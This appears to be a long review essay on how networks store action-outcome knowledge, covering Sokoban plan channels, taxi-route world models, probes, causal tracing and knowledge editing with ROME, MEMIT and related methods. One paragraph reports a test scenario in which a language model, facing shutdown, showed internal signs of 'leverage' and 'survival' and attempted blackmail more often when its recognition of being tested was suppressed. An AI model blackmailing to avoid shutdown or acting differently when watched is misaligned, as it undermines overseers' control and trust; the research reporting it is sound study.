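Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced the construction of such plans to the network's weights. They could read the plans from single channels, without probes. A channel is a grid with one activation for each square, and a high value in one of the "right" channels means the agent will push a box right from that square. They classified 59 of the network's 96 channels as carrying plans. Erasing what those 59 carried over from the previous step caused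 a 57.6 per cent drop in the solve rate, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. To control for the number of channels, they did the same to 37 plan channels chosen at random, and the solve rate dropped by 41.3 per cent.

They could also steer the agent by changing these channels. Changing the channels for the agent's own movement succeeded in 53.2 per cent of cases, compared with 20.7 per cent when using a probe. For box movements, the rates were closer, at 86.3 and 82.5 per cent. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that were only correlated with the plan, like the second unit in the example above.

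The network builds its plans with kernels, which are small grids of weights applied identically at every square. Suppose a corridor has six squares, with a box on square 2 and a target on square 5, so the agent must push the box right from squares 2, 3 and 4. In a simplified version of the process, the network first activates the "right" channel at square 2, where the box is, and at square 4, next to the target. One kernel then copies activation one square to the right, because a box pushed right from square 2 will be on square 3, ready for the next push. Another kernel copies activation backwards from the target. The two partial plans meet, leaving the channel active at squares 2 to 4. If a wall blocks the corridor, the network puts a negative value there, and the same kernels carry that value back along the route until the plan disappears and another can replace it.

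The shift of one square is knowledge of what a push leads to, and it is stored in the weights. Taufeeque and colleagues describe it as part of a learned transition model. It comes close to an explicit representation, because the channel stands for the action, the shifted position stands for the outcome, and the network uses the link between them when it plans. The same kernel works at every square, so it is also a common cause in Davies's sense. This is partly because the designers chose an architecture that reuses its weights across the board. A network without that feature might have to learn the effect of a push separately for each square.

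Even here, the rule is stored in several places. The network has 20 channels for box movements, including six for pushes to the right, and the clean shift of one square is an average over many kernels. An engineer who wanted pushes to the right to move boxes two squares would probably have to change several kernels. Taufeeque and colleagues made a simpler change to the weights. They multiplied the kernels that extend plans by 1.4, and the network, which had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, solved a 40-by-40 level. This supports their account of what the kernels do, but the change made plans reach further without altering the predicted result of a push.

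The plan channels also resemble the values Q(s, a) of reinforcement learning, because when two routes conflict, the one with stronger activations prevails. Changing these channels would therefore change how the network ranks actions as well as what it predicts.

### A taxi network without a coherent map

A network can also predict well from a patchwork of partial rules. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, using a map of 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 stretches of street. The networks chose a legal turn nearly 100 per cent of the time and usually found the shortest route. Their activations also appeared to encode the taxi's current location, so a probe would have suggested that they had learned the map.

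Vafa and colleagues then reconstructed the street map implied by the networks' directions. It looked little like Manhattan, and included streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that crossed other streets. The networks' route-finding also broke down when detours forced them off their chosen path, whereas a driver with a coherent map could plan a new route from wherever the detour left her. These networks don't contradict the theorem of Richens and colleagues, because they fail on detours and so don't reach the range of goals the theorem requires.

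A variant of the game Connect-4 shows why next-step accuracy can mislead. Players drop discs into any of seven columns that is not full, and each column holds 1,000 discs. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions. Vafa and colleagues therefore compare longer continuations. A network with a coherent model should allow the same continuations after any two sequences of moves that lead to the same position. If the sequences lead to different positions, it should allow at least one continuation after one sequence but not after the other.

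By these tests, networks trained on Othello were also far from recovering the true game. This is compatible with the earlier findings, since a network may represent the board well enough for a probe to read it and still treat the same board differently depending on which moves led to it. The tests are strict, because even a mostly correct map would fail them, but the failures on detours show that the taxi networks' errors mattered in practice.

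Vafa and others proposed a different test in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They repeatedly train a network on small artificial datasets that fit a proposed world model, then check whether it extends each dataset as that model implies. For example, if a network has learned Newton's laws from the orbits of planets, it should use them when it learns a new task about forces. The networks trained on orbits predicted them well but did not use Newton's laws in the new task. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) instead uses adversarial sequences, which are inputs chosen to expose errors.

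All these tests use a network's outputs, so they don't locate anything in its weights. But they help show whether the network stores a single map or a patchwork, which a probe that reads the taxi's location can't show. The difference matters for editing, because an engineer may be able to close a street with one change if the network stores a single map, but not if it stores a patchwork.

### Sentence-like structure in language models

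Language models may have something closer to Fodor's sentences than a game network's predictions, which are grids and directions. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) studied how a model with 13 billion parameters represents passages such as "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru." Ordinary probes could read the names and countries from the activations, but it was harder to find what connects Alice with Laos rather than Peru.

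Their answer is that each activation has two components, one for the word and one that marks what it belongs with. "Alice" and "Laos" have matching markers, and so do "Bob" and "Peru". Feng and colleagues found these markers within 50 of the 5,120 dimensions of the model's activations. When they swapped the markers of two people, the model answered questions as if the people had swapped countries. The representation has parts that can be recombined, as Fodor's argument predicts.

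Each test passage contained six facts about two people. The probes recovered all six in 97 per cent of simple passages and 55 per cent of passages rewritten as stories, though they got most of the individual facts right even in the stories. The probes also stayed accurate when the model answered incorrectly. After the instruction "Always answer the opposite", the model's answers about simple passages scored only 0.49 for overlap with the truth, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the probes scored 0.99, so the correct facts were still present in the activations.

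These representations lack the relation between two things, which knowledge of what actions do requires. The probes do not read "lives in" from the activations; Feng and colleagues infer it from the fact that Laos is a country. Their measure of matching is also symmetric, so it can pair "valve" with "pump" but cannot distinguish "the valve stops the pump" from "the pump stops the valve". Because the passage supplied the facts, the experiment shows how a model holds information in its activations while reading, not how its weights store what it learned in training. Feng and colleagues leave changes of state, such as what happens to an object after someone moves it, to future work.

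Studies of whether language models track changes in the states of objects have had mixed results. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) used probes to look for these states, such as the colour and amount of liquid in a beaker. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) notes that probes had suggested that language models track such states to some extent, but that a test based on the models' own predictions gave different results. The models either did not capture the state or did not use it.

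*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tests a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, on texts in which objects move between seven boxes. After a series of operations, probes did not find a consistent record of what all the boxes contained. A probe can score well without finding such a record. If every box holds three objects, a probe that always answers "not in this box" is right about 18 of the 21 objects. The model might still answer a question about one box by looking back at the operations that involved it, in which case it would work out their outcome only when asked.

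### Words a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for intermediate conclusions that language models reach but do not output. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they calculated how a small change to the activations in a given layer would affect the model's tendency to produce that word, either immediately or later. They averaged these effects over a thousand texts to get one direction for each word. At any moment, the directions most strongly present in the activations correspond to words that the model is ready to produce, though it may never do so.

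When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", this list included "spider". Exchanging the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, such exchanges produced the matching answer 70 per cent of the time. A single exchange of "France" for "China" also changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent, so the model can use the same temporary state to answer different questions. In a wider set of these tests, the exchange succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when Gurnee and colleagues doubled its strength.

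In the spider experiment, Gurnee and colleagues inserted "ant" into the activations, but not the fact that ants have six legs. The later layers supplied that fact from their weights, though the result does not show whether the weights store it as a separate item. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 became prominent in that order in successive layers. Training is very unlikely to have stored the answer to that particular sum. A model could similarly work out what a valve does instead of retrieving a stored answer.

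Gurnee and colleagues also examined the weights and found that some layers amplify these word directions about ten times as strongly as random ones. This helps explain why many later processes can use the same word. The finding describes how the weights act on a temporary state, but not how they store facts.

Some knowledge guides behaviour without depending on these states. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared on the list whether the model had to name the language or continue the text. Replacing it with "French" changed the language the model named, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In another, the model broke its lines at about the right length with no number on the list, although numbers appeared when someone asked how long the lines were. A controller could be divided similarly, like Rosa with her two stores, so that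 changing "pump stops" on its list altered what it reports about the valve but not what it does.

The same method gives a partial view of language models that act as agents. In a test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 read in a company's emails that an executive who was having an affair planned to shut the model down. Before the model wrote anything, the method's list of words included "leverage" as the model read about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" as it read about the shutdown. These words suggest that the model was assessing what it could do and what would follow, but a list of single words cannot express that a particular action leads to a particular outcome. Gurnee and colleagues did intervene in this scenario, but they suppressed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which showed that the model recognised a test. Attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. No published study seems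 to have read a language-model agent's prediction about a possible action, changed only that prediction, and checked whether the agent then chose differently.

Such an experiment would still change the prediction only temporarily. In the Sokoban study, Bush and colleagues added the "never" vectors to the short route at every step. The weights stayed the same, so the network could compute the short route again as soon as they stopped. To make a lasting change to what a network has learned about an action, researchers must change its weights, but they can't tell which ones to change just by reading a prediction from the activations.

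## Where do language models store such associations, and does finding the place show where to edit?

Researchers have searched for the weights that store knowledge mostly in language models, using mostly facts about well-known things, such as which city a landmark is in. The best-known method corrupts and restores a model's activations to find where the model recalls a fact, then rewrites the fact there. The rewriting works well, but later experiments showed that it works almost as well in places where the search did not find the fact.

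Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of activations for each one. In every layer, the attention part adds information from earlier tokens to each list, and the feed-forward part processes each list separately and adds the result to it.

### Keys and values

Feed-forward parts contain about two thirds of a transformer's weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that they work as a memory. Each feed-forward part has two matrices of weights. Every row of one matrix is a key k, and the matching row of the other is a value v. If x is a token's list of activations, the output is

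output = f(x·k₁)v₁ + f(x·k₂)v₂ + …

The function f turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A key that matches x well gives its value a large multiplier, and the value then makes certain next words more likely. For example, one key might match phrases about a period of time that end in "a", such as "they stayed for a", and its value might make "while" more likely.

Geva and colleagues tested this idea on a 16-layer model with 4,096 keys in each layer. For each of 160 keys, they retrieved the 25 passages that activated it most and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. In the lower layers, the passages often ended in the same word, while in the upper layers they tended to share a topic, such as television programmes. The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, the word that a value favoured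 most matched the word that came after the passage that most activated its key up to 3.5 per cent of the time. This is far above the 0.0004 per cent expected by chance, but leaves most values unexplained.

Each entry in a feed-forward layer has its own key and value, but a single entry rarely determines the layer's prediction. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 per cent of a layer's entries, and in at least 68 per cent of cases the layer's top prediction for the next word differed from the top prediction of every individual entry. Researchers still describe these layers as key-value memories, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents this as one interpretation of what they do.

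### Breaking a fact and repairing it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tried to find where a model recalls a particular fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the clean run, the model answers "Seattle", and the researchers save all its activations. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the tokens for "Space Needle", so the model usually no longer answers "Seattle". In the third run, they add the same noise but restore the saved activations at one token and one layer. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, those activations carried information about the answer.

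*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives figures for a similar sentence. The noise reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, so restoring a list could raise it by up to 0.922.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one list at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, raised it by 8.7 points. Most of this effect came from the feed-forward parts, whose contribution at that token peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Restoring lists just before the answer also helped, but by then the model has nearly finished computing the answer.

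They then froze the feed-forward parts at their corrupted values and repeated the test. Restoring a list in the lowest layers now had little effect, because the later feed-forward parts could no longer respond to it. They inferred from this that feed-forward parts in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to where the model uses it.

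Causal tracing locates information in activations, but the hypothesis is about weights. The activations restored at layer 15 contain everything that earlier layers have added. Hase and colleagues also note that researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers together to measure the feed-forward parts, so the trace identifies a range of layers rather than a single one.

### Moving the Space Needle to Paris

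Meng and colleagues developed an editing method called Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, to test whether the weights in these layers store facts. ROME treats the second matrix of one feed-forward part as a matrix memory, like the four-weight example earlier. The key is the whole pattern of activity that a subject produces across the feed-forward part's thousands of units, whereas Geva and colleagues gave each unit its own key.

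Suppose an engineer wants the model to place the Space Needle in Paris. She first computes the key k by putting 50 short random texts in front of "Space Needle", recording the units' activity at the last token of the name each time, and taking the average.

Next, she needs a value v that makes the model answer "Paris". She starts with the feed-forward part's output at that token and adjusts it until "Paris" becomes the likely answer, without yet changing any weights. She also penalizes changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower.

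Finally, she changes the matrix W so that k produces v:

new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)·k)

The difference v − Wk is the change needed to turn the old output, Wk, into the new one, v. The matrix C, estimated from a sample of Wikipedia, records which patterns of activity are common in ordinary text. Multiplying by C⁻¹ directs the change away from common patterns, which reduces the damage to other facts.

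If C weighted all patterns equally, the formula would give the same edit we made to the red valve earlier. If inputs like the green valve's key, (1, 0), were far more common, so that C = [[99, 0], [0, 1]], the change would be about [[0.01, 0.99], [−0.02, −1.98]]. This edit would still give the red valve its new outcome, but it would hardly change the green valve's prediction. In GPT-2 XL, the matrix has about 10 million weights, and a single edit can change nearly all of them.

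Meng and colleagues tested ROME on thousands of false facts. The table gives their results for GPT-2 XL as percentages. "New answer" is how often the model gives the false answer a higher probability than the true one, and "paraphrases" is the same measure for reworded prompts. "Similar subjects" is how often the model still gives the right answer the higher probability for related subjects that the edit should not affect.

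| Method | New answer | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Further training on the new fact | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Further training with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

This is strong evidence that a single fact can be changed on its own even when it is spread over many weights. ROME changed a matrix in which all items share weights, yet the model answered questions about similar subjects nearly as well as before. In one example, an edited model described Pierre Curie as a physician in response to several differently worded prompts, but did not give the physicist Robert Millikan a medical career.

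ROME was a research tool that edited one fact at a time, and later methods extended its calculation. MEMIT, from the same group, spreads its changes over several layers and can edit up to 10,000 facts. AlphaEdit, presented by Junfeng Fang and colleagues in 2025, removes the part of each change that would alter the outputs for a sample of keys the engineer wants to protect. ROME also remains in use. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) identifies which layer a ROME edit altered by using the simple form of the change, one list of numbers multiplied by another.

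### From landmarks to valves

The fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris suits these methods unusually well because it has a subject with a distinctive name and one short right answer. In "Turning the red valve stops the pump", by contrast, the effect depends on the verb as well as the valve, yet "opening the valve" and "closing the valve" end in the same token. A model can also express the outcome in many ways, such as "the flow ceases" or "the motor falls silent". The outcome may also depend on the situation, since turning the valve has no effect if the pump is already off. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not investigate logical, spatial or numerical knowledge.

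Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*, studied statements closer to knowledge of what actions lead to, such as "soil absorbs oil" and "sunglasses block sun". Because such statements can be completed correctly in many ways, they asked GPT-2 models only whether each one was plausible. Without training for this task, GPT-2 XL was right about half the time, no better than guessing, and causal tracing showed no clear location. After training, it was right about three quarters of the time, and causal tracing showed clear locations, with the strongest effects in early layers, around layer 5 for the subject and verb and layer 12 for the object.

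Gupta and colleagues conclude that tracing needs a model that performs the task well. That makes sense, because noise can't remove an answer the model doesn't have. But the additional training may also have created the locations that the tracing then found. If so, they show where the model learned to make true-or-false judgements rather than where it had stored its knowledge of soil and oil.

They then adapted MEMIT to correct the model's mistakes. In one collection of statements, edits keyed to the verb worked best and raised the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy out of 100, from 76.5 to 91.9. Further training raised it to 80.9 at best. In the other collection, edits keyed to the object worked best. The subject is therefore not always the right place to edit knowledge of actions.

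The edits were less precise than this score suggests. For the first collection, Gupta and colleagues also tested statements related to the ones they had edited. The verb edits corrected 88 per cent of the original mistakes, but the model got only 37 per cent of paraphrases right, compared with 34 per cent before editing. The edits also changed 42 per cent of its judgements about other statements, which should have stayed the same. Object edits in the other collection did better, with 48 per cent of paraphrases right and 16 per cent of unrelated judgements changed. ROME's results on landmarks therefore don't reliably predict how well editing works for common sense.

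In the same area, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Commonsense Knowledge Editing Based on Free-Text in LLMs*, used longer answers. They built 15,600 items from ATOMIC, a database of everyday events. Some of these come close to action-outcome knowledge, such as "PersonX accepts PersonY appointment, resulting in", which should lead to "personX travels to appointment". Because many wordings would be acceptable, they had two language models judge how close each output was to the expected answer, instead of measuring the probability of one word.

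They report that this knowledge is spread over both the feed-forward and the attention parts, and that the attention locations are especially scattered. The scatter may reflect how the model stores the knowledge, but the test itself could also produce it. Answers average 16 tokens, and different layers may matter for different words. Some layers may also help the model phrase an answer without storing anything about appointments.

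For each item, Huang and colleagues' editing method picks the three layers that change the activations most and edits only those. They report that this works, so even by their own account an engineer does not have to edit every place that holds part of an item.

*CounterMoral* (2026) uses ROME to edit moral judgements about actions in GPT-2 XL, taking the key from the last token of the phrase that describes the action. It uses a standard layer instead of tracing each judgement. But an engineer could change whether a model approves of turning the valve without changing what it expects to happen to the pump.

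*What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) includes an example about choosing an action. GPT-2 XL completed "To treat my toothache, I should see a" with "dentist", but after a ROME edit it produced "lawyer". When the sentence mentioned "tooth pain" instead, the edited model still produced "dentist". ROME takes its key from the last token of the subject, so two phrases with the same meaning can have quite different keys. The example is also closer to the appliance expert's rule than to the novice's belief, because it goes from a problem to what one should do about it. The test doesn't show what the model predicts a dentist or a lawyer would do to the tooth.

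A model may not store a separate item for each action. In 2024, Laura Ruis and colleagues estimated which training documents had influenced language models' answers. For factual questions, the influential documents differed from question to question and often contained the answer. For questions that required mathematical reasoning, the same documents tended to influence many questions of one type, and they often showed how to carry out a procedure. If a model predicts the effects of valves in a similar way, it might apply what it has learned about pipes and flow to a valve it has never read about. An engineer changing its prediction for the red valve would then have no stored item to replace, though she could still add an exception. But Ruis and colleagues did not test predictions about physical actions, and a document's influence does not show where in the weights its effect lies.

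There is therefore very little direct evidence about action-outcome associations. The experiments on plausibility, everyday events and moral judgements each cover part of the problem, but none tests whether editing what a model expects one action to cause in a given situation changes the model's choice of actions to match.

### The neuron for plurals

Before ROME, Dai and colleagues made a stronger claim about location. They argued that a fact depends on "knowledge neurons", usually two to five units in a model's feed-forward layers. To find them, researchers raise a unit's activation in small steps from zero to its normal value and add up how much each step affects the probability of the right answer. They then set the units with the highest totals to zero and check whether the answer becomes less likely.

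Niu and colleagues applied this method to grammar. In the model BERT, they found one unit for singular words such as "this" and another for plural words such as "these". These units were about as easy to locate as units for facts such as capital cities, and were in the same upper layers. Switching off the plural unit also made the model less likely to use other plural words, including "both" and "several".

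It also made "scattered" less likely. That word appears more often before plural nouns, but English grammar also allows "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues conclude that the unit tracks which words tend to occur together, not the grammatical rule. They also found that switching such units off shifted the probabilities but changed at most 5.2 per cent of the model's choices between a grammatical form and an ungrammatical one, so the rest of the network usually still produced the right form.

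These results weaken the claim that a few units store a fact. An engineer who found a unit that made "stops the pump" more likely after "red valve" would not know whether the unit encoded what the valve does or only that the phrases often occur together. In Meng and colleagues' test, editing knowledge neurons made GPT-2 XL prefer the new answer in only 28.7 per cent of cases, compared with 22.2 per cent without editing.

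Niu and colleagues go further and argue that feed-forward parts store patterns of word use, not knowledge. Part of their evidence is that an edited model can give Rome as the capital of Canada yet still continue "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". But this failure is mostly evidence about the edit, and doesn't show whether the original model used one mechanism for both sentences or stored them separately, as Meng and colleagues believe. Many patterns of word use could also amount to a great deal of knowledge about valves if they worked together to support the right inferences and choices. To show that the feed-forward parts don't store knowledge, Niu and colleagues would need evidence that the patterns don't work together in this way.

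### Editing where the fact is not

As evidence for their account of storage, Meng and colleagues showed that, averaged over many facts, ROME generalised best in roughly the same middle layers where tracing had found the strongest effects. Hase and colleagues tested whether this also held for individual facts. If it does, then when tracing finds the Space Needle's location at layer 17 and another landmark's at layer 5, the best layer to edit should differ between the two.

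They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion weights, already answered correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at nine layers and edited the fact at each of those layers in turn. They scored an edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved:

score = (new probability − old probability) / (1 − old probability)

An edit that raised "Paris" from 0.02 to 0.99 would score 0.97/0.98, or about 99 per cent. ROME's average score was 99 per cent at layer 6, its usual layer in this model, and above 96 per cent at every other tested layer except the last. Edits to layers 4 to 9, where editors usually work, succeeded even for the many facts that tracing had located elsewhere.

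At layer 6, facts with stronger traces were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13, and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent. An engineer would therefore do better to ignore the tracing results and always edit at the layer with the highest average score.

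These results may partly reflect how often the edits succeeded, since near-uniform success leaves little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also measured success with paraphrases, where the scores varied more. Layer explained 27.9 per cent of that variation, and tracing added only 2.4 percentage points. They found similar results with another dataset, with GPT-2 XL, and when they located facts by setting activations to zero instead of restoring them.

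They then changed the goal of the edit to see whether tracing would help with a different task. The table shows the largest increase in explained variation from tracing, in percentage points, across four editing methods.

| Goal of the edit | Most added by tracing |
|---|---|
| Make the model give a false answer | 0.2 |
| Make it give the answer that it gave with a noisy subject | 1.5 |
| Make the true answer less likely | 0.3 |
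| Make the true answer more likely | 1.1 |
| Make it give the true answer despite a noisy subject | 3.2 |

Only the last goal, which Hase and colleagues call Fact Forcing, shows a clear positive relation between tracing results and editing success. It also most resembles causal tracing, since both try to recover the right answer from a damaged input. But even here the choice of layer mattered far more than the tracing results, and people would not normally want such an edit. The weak relation for making a true answer less likely matters more to someone who wants to remove knowledge, although lowering an answer's probability is not the same as deleting what the model knows.

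Hase and colleagues studied short factual prompts and models with at most 6 billion weights, so their results may not hold for larger models or for knowledge of actions. They still believe tracing reveals something about where a model carries information, but they suggest that understanding a model's mechanisms may not help anyone change it. Niu and colleagues agree with their findings about tracing but reject that suggestion. They think researchers have focused too narrowly on feed-forward parts and need to understand the whole circuit that produces an answer.

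### What a successful edit proves

Many researchers have reasoned in the opposite direction, from a successful edit to a location. They locate a behaviour, edit the model there, and take the edit's success as confirmation that the location is right. This is good evidence only if an edit elsewhere would probably have failed. If edits succeed 99 times in 100 at the right location and 96 times in 100 at a wrong one, a success multiplies the odds that the location is right by 99/96, or about 1.03, which is almost no evidence.

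Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this reasoning by looking for the best possible edit at a given location. They adapted techniques for training a whole model to behave as developers want, using them to change only the model's internal activations at chosen locations. In one example, the usual evidence for a location looked strong, but the best edits at randomly chosen locations could change the behaviour as effectively as training the full model. They conclude that a successful edit provides little or no evidence that its location encodes the behaviour.

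This undermines one argument that language models store separate items. ROME's success, like the paraphrase results that Budding cites, may reflect something the edit added rather than a separate item the model already had.

In 2025, Lee and colleagues asked the same question about unlearning. Some unlearning methods change only the weights that seem to hold the unwanted knowledge. *LACUNA* (2026) summarises their finding as showing that success did not causally depend on changing the weights that localisation had picked out.

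All these comparisons are limited because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact. If researchers use one localisation method to define the right answer, they can only measure how well other methods agree with it. *LACUNA* avoids this by choosing which weights will store certain knowledge before the model sees the relevant data, so researchers can check whether a method finds those weights. A model trained this way may not resemble an ordinary one, but a localisation method that failed even this test would be hard to trust on ordinary models.

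### Why the wrong layer can work

An edit can succeed even when it is made far from the original fact. Suppose that five layers add 0.5, 1, 3, 1 and 0.5 to a model's preference for "Seattle" over "Paris". The total is 6, so the model outputs "Seattle". Layer 3 contributes most, but an engineer doesn't have to edit it to change the answer. If she makes layer 5 contribute −7.5 instead of 0.5, the total becomes −2 and the model outputs "Paris", even though layers 1 to 4 still favour "Seattle" as much as before.

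Hase and colleagues suggest that in real models, too, an edit in one layer can override information that other layers have built up. ROME is well suited to this because the engineer searches for a v that makes the whole model output "Paris", without having to find or delete what the other layers contribute towards "Seattle".

Part of the mismatch may also arise because each layer adds to a running total that later layers can read. Tracing can therefore find the answer in activations far from the weights that first supplied it, and an engineer could successfully edit those weights even though the trace pointed elsewhere. This explains why tracing may fail to locate the weights that supplied the answer, but not why edits work at nearly every layer.

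Redundancy could also explain the mismatch. If the model stores a fact in several layers, an engineer may find a copy wherever she edits. To test this, Hase and colleagues looked separately at 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. If redundancy caused the mismatch, tracing should have predicted editing success better for these facts, but it added only 0.2 percentage points. Overriding explains this result more easily. If the five layers contributed 0, 0, 6, 0 and 0, making layer 5 contribute −8 would still change the answer, even though the fact was stored entirely in layer 3.

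The test doesn't rule out redundancy, because tracing may miss some copies. Restoring a list shows that it is enough to bring back an answer, but doesn't show that the model would fail without it. Redundancy would also matter much more for removal than for replacement. In the original example, deleting layer 3's contribution reduces the total from 6 to 3, and the model still outputs "Seattle".

Each layer in a real model adds to a total and also responds to what earlier layers have produced. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact, and cited evidence that changing the order of a transformer's layers makes little difference. Hase and colleagues cite evidence that reordering layers can badly damage a model, which makes it surprising that edits succeed at so many different layers. They leave open how an edit overrides what the model has stored.

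Two of these explanations don't help decide whether a network's knowledge is only a disposition. Information would pass through many layers whether the weights stored a sentence-like item or only a tendency to answer "Seattle". Redundancy is also possible either way, because a model could have several copies of an explicit item, like the station's database and its backup, or several mechanisms that each produce the same tendency.

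Overriding matters more because it may let an engineer change an answer without finding what produced it. The argument that distributed storage makes knowledge hard to edit assumed that nobody can find, change or remove an item that has no separable part. But if an edit can override the old answer from almost any layer, the engineer can change that answer even if nothing in the original network was separable. A dispositionalist can therefore accept ROME's success without admitting that the model contained an explicit fact about the Space Needle. But she can no longer argue that the lack of such a fact must make the answer hard to change.

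## When one item is edited, do its consequences change too?

Suppose a language model helps to run the pumping station. It answers that turning the red valve stops the pump, and an engineer edits it to answer that turning the valve starts the pump. If the edit changed the model's stored knowledge and not just that one answer, its other answers and its actions should change too. It should predict the new outcome when the question is worded differently, such as "What happens if a visitor leans on the red tap?" It should name the red valve when someone asks which control starts the pump. It should also combine the new fact with others, so if a running pump drains the cellar, it should answer that turning the valve drains the cellar. When it plans or acts, it should turn the valve to start the pump and leave the valve alone when the pump has to stop. Researchers call these further changes ripple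 effects.

How far an edit's effects spread should depend on how the model stores the knowledge. If the model explicitly represents the valve's effect, editing that representation should affect every answer and action the model works out from it. If it has tacit knowledge in Davies's sense, answers with a common cause should change together, but a plan from another mechanism may stay the same. If it has only separate tendencies, one for each kind of question, changing one should not change the others.

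When an edit changes a fact but not its consequences, the result is hard to interpret. A model that stores the fact as an explicit item may also have stored conclusions it drew from that item earlier, and these would survive the edit. The edit may also have missed the item and only overridden the answer it produced. Unchanged consequences are therefore better evidence about the edit than about how the model stored the fact. Consequences that do change are better evidence of a shared item, unless someone trained the model on each of them.

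### Does the new answer survive an ordinary question?

In 2023, researchers began to measure ripple effects, the changes that should follow from an edit. According to *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2024), Roi Cohen and colleagues showed that an edit can leave a model with an incoherent picture of the world. Also in 2023, Zexuan Zhong and colleagues published MQuAKE, a set of questions that a model can answer only by combining edited facts with others. Edited models often gave the new fact correctly but still failed these questions. By 2025, researchers also doubted that the edited answers themselves were as reliable as the published scores suggested.

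In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six editing methods to try to correct models' wrong answers. Such methods succeed about 96 per cent of the time on standard tests, but the average success rate was 38.5 per cent when an edited Llama-2 model had to answer as it would for an ordinary user.

Much of the difference came from a practice called teacher forcing. For example, after one edit, the model should answer "Horacio Coppola" when asked whom Grete Stern married. Under teacher forcing, the tester supplies "Horacio" before the model produces "Coppola", so a model that would have begun with "Juan" still gets credit for the surname. Testers also cut off the output at the length of the right answer, so they missed cases where a model gave the right name and then added something false.

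ROME did better than most methods, but on Llama-3-8B its success rate fell from 98.7 to 69.1 per cent for the question used in the edit, and from 86.5 to 57.0 per cent for paraphrases. Meng and colleagues reported higher scores for ROME because they compared the probabilities of the new and old answers. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in a row, the methods' average success rate dropped to about 10 per cent.

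An edit that passes an ordinary test can still fail when the old answer is mentioned first. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model edited to name Donald Trump instead of Joe Biden as president of the United States. The model completed "The President of the United States is" with the new name, but returned to the old one when the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" came first. Llama-3-8B edited with AlphaEdit gave the new answer to the direct prompt every time. But it went back to the old answer in 73 per cent of cases when a Wikipedia summary about that answer came first, and in 35 per cent when a question like the one about Biden did. With ROME, the figures were 55 and 38 per cent.

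These figures don't estimate how often edits fail in general, because Xie and colleagues selected test cases in which edited models had reverted. Mentioning a name also makes a model more likely to repeat it, whatever its weights store. Their measurements inside the model are more informative. In the early layers, at the last token of the subject, the new answer ranked above the old one. The old answer overtook it in later layers, where certain attention heads (the separate units within the attention part) brought the old answer to the end of the prompt. They report that the weights of these heads encode the old answer. ROME and AlphaEdit change only feed-forward weights, so they would leave the old answer in these heads.

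Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, told edited models to choose between the old answer and the new one "based on your own memories". One model gave the new answer, "DC Universe", in an ordinary test, but picked the original, "New Gods", when shown both. Across the three editing methods tested, models chose the new answer much less often than the usual scores suggest. One method had made the new answer far more probable than the old one, but this preference did not carry over to the multiple-choice questions. If the edit had changed a single item that produced both the free answer and the choice, both should have changed.

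### Two steps from the edit

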